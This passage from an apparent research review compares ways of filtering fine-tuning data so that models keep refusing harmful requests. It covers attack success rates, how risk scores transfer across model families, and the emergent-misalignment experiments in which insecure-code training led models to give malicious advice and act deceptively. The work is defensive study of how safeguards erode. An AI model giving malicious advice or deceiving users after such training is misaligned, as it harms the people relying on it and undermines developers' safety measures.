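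The tests on larger models support scoring with a small model to save computation. But the riskiest group did less damage as the model grew, with an ASR of 71.3% at 8 billion parameters, 55.1% at 14 billion and 28.9% at 32 billion. Either the larger models are less affected by this data or the small model's scores miss the examples that would damage them most. Ranking the same data with the 32-billion-parameter model's own scores would help settle this.

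The order also held when moving from LoRA to full fine-tuning, but the learning rate was a tenth as high and only eight points separate first place from last. Scores that carry over from LoRA to full fine-tuning may not carry over in the other direction, since the examples that Springer and colleagues selected by gradient matching did extra damage to a small Llama model only with full fine-tuning.

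### Filters built with other models

For SafeTulu, a Qwen model with 600 million parameters scored the data for four larger models from three families. All four had their lowest ASR with SafeTulu, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that their scores generalize across model families and to larger models. The scores did transfer, but Reddy and colleagues didn't build a filter with each target model's own gradients, so we don't know whether that would have lowered ASR further.

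Wu and colleagues designed their filter to carry over to other models. They argue that a score from one model reflects how that model represents text, so an example that looks safe to Llama may still weaken Qwen's refusals. Their example, a harmless technical answer about computer security, is hypothetical, but the same problem occurred in practice when Llama had a 28.0% ASR after training on the data that Qwen's scores ranked safest.

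Their version of DataShield combines scores from three models: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, it finds the layers where scaling the weights changes refusals most, as LARF does, but keeps several layers instead of one. It condenses those layers' hidden states at an example's last token into a single vector $h$.

The reference data consists of harmful requests paired with harmful answers and with safe responses. LARF would average the vectors for each set. Wu and colleagues instead keep the few perpendicular directions that capture most of the squared length of the vectors in the set. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, and the share of an example's squared length that lies along them is

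$$\phi(h, U) = \frac{\lVert U U^\top h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The risk score is the share for the harmful directions minus the share for the safe ones, averaged over the $K$ models:

$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \phi\!\left(h^{(k)}, U^{(k)}_{\text{unsafe}}\right) - \phi\!\left(h^{(k)}, U^{(k)}_{\text{safe}}\right) \right]$$

For example, suppose that in one model $h = (3, 4, 0)$, the harmful directions are the first two axes, and the safe directions are the last two. The harmful share is $25/25 = 1$ and the safe share is $16/25 = 0.64$, so this model contributes $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ to the average. The method averages scores rather than vectors because the coordinates of one model's activations don't correspond to those of another's.

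Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest part of Alpaca and fine-tuned four models that played no role in the scoring. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI. LARF and SOT, which learns weights that favor data resembling safe references, had the advantage of using the target model.

| Fine-tuned model | No filtering | Random removal | LARF | SOT | Filter from three other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
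| Phi-3-medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 22.7% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

The transferred filter cut the attack success rate by 63% to 72% and beat both methods for every model, while scores on a test of general usefulness fell by at most half a point. Qwen3-4B, the only target related to one of the three scoring models, benefited no more than the others. This is the best evidence that a filter can protect models it wasn't built with. The filter both combines several models and keeps several directions instead of one average, so the table doesn't show which of these explains its advantage.

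Scores for single tokens are even harder to carry over, because models split text into tokens differently. One model may treat "malware" as a single token while another splits it into "mal" and "ware", so a list of risky tokens made for the first doesn't fit the second. Wu and colleagues therefore also divide each response into stretches of text at sentence boundaries, punctuation and spaces before any model processes it. They score each stretch by how much it raises the risk measure over the text before it, and leave the riskiest stretches out of the training loss. On Alpaca, this gave an ASR of 11.2% for Phi-3 and 10.1% for Qwen3-4B. TOSS, which scores single tokens, gave 39.5% and 38.2%, and its result for Qwen3-4B was worse than with no filtering.

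### The insecure-code experiments

The least favorable evidence about transfer concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and others showed that models trained to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

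Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity can connect the code with this broader harm. They took two models that had already become misaligned in this way, a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to code and used Claude 5 Opus to filter the responses down to the clearly misaligned ones. They used SimpleLoRIF to score 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were, on average, to those of the misaligned responses.

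They measured the result by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 0.5 and 0.2 and two secure ones score 0.3 and 0.1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 means that secure examples tend to score higher than insecure ones.

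They repeated the test with the original models, before the insecure-code training, and with harmful responses from the other model family:

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful responses | AUC after misalignment | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

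The last column matters most for forecasting, because a developer screening data has only the original model. Before fine-tuning, the score barely separated the two kinds of code, and for Mistral it did slightly worse than chance. With this many examples, chance would typically move the AUC by only about 0.005, so the small departures from 0.5 probably reflect a real difference between the two sets, but one too small for a filter to rely on.

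Transfer worked in only one direction. The misaligned Mistral model separated insecure from secure code almost as well using Qwen's harmful responses as using its own. The misaligned Qwen model did much worse than chance using Mistral's responses. It ranked the secure example higher in about three out of four pairs, so a filter based on those scores would have removed mostly secure code.

Unlike in the other transfer tests, Reddy and colleagues kept the scoring model the same and changed the source of the harmful responses, and they didn't train any model on the scored data. Their experiment therefore tests an assumption behind most anchor-based scores, that harmful answers from another source are a valid reference for the scoring model.

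Using a larger model for scoring didn't always help. The AUC for Qwen coding models that had not been trained on insecure code rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The smallest model, which is close in size to the one that scored SafeTulu, could not distinguish insecure code from secure code.

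### Why refusal loss may carry over more easily

Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code leads to unrelated harm less directly than ordinary data weakens refusals, and that its effect therefore depends more on the particular model and its training. This is plausible, and the other experiments point to several reasons why refusal loss might be less specific to one model.

The scores may transfer mostly because they detect format. Representation matching selected only lists from Alpaca, and a list has the same format whichever model is trained on it. On Llama-3, these lists kept a 31-point margin over random data, compared with 17 points for the more varied examples chosen by the gradient score, although the two sets did equally well on Gemma. If format explains most of the transfer, a simple classifier that detects lists and arithmetic might work nearly as well as a transferred score.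 The reward model's results support this explanation because they show that text alone predicts a good deal, although the reward model may have picked out unsafe entries that remained in the data.

Aligned models may also lose their refusals in similar ways, because developers pretrain them on overlapping internet text and then train them to refuse the same sorts of requests. Zhang and colleagues found a direction that separates complying from refusing at a similar depth in three models, and in each the riskiest Dolly examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions. That direction exists before fine-tuning, so harmless data can push any of these models along it. By contrast, the near-chance AUCs before misalignment suggest that the connection between insecure code and malicious advice forms only during training, and it could form differently in each model.

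Two findings complicate this account. Anna Soligo and others, whom Reddy and colleagues cite, found that different misaligned fine-tuned models converge on a shared internal representation of misalignment, so one would expect better transfer than an AUC of 0.247. In the experiments with speech models, which did concern refusals, the kind of similarity that best predicted the damage differed from model to model. A more direct test would score one dataset with several models, match the examples for format and length, and check whether the scores still agree.

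None of these experiments used a current frontier model. The largest model tested was Llama-2-70B, from 2023, and the newest were open-weight models from 2025, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. He and colleagues tested only models that also have a public version without refusal training, so that their results would add no new risk. Outsiders can't compute gradients or hidden states for a closed model, so a customer who fine-tunes one through its developer's service could only use scores computed from another model or from the text alone. The 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show that harmless data can weaken the refusals of closed models too.
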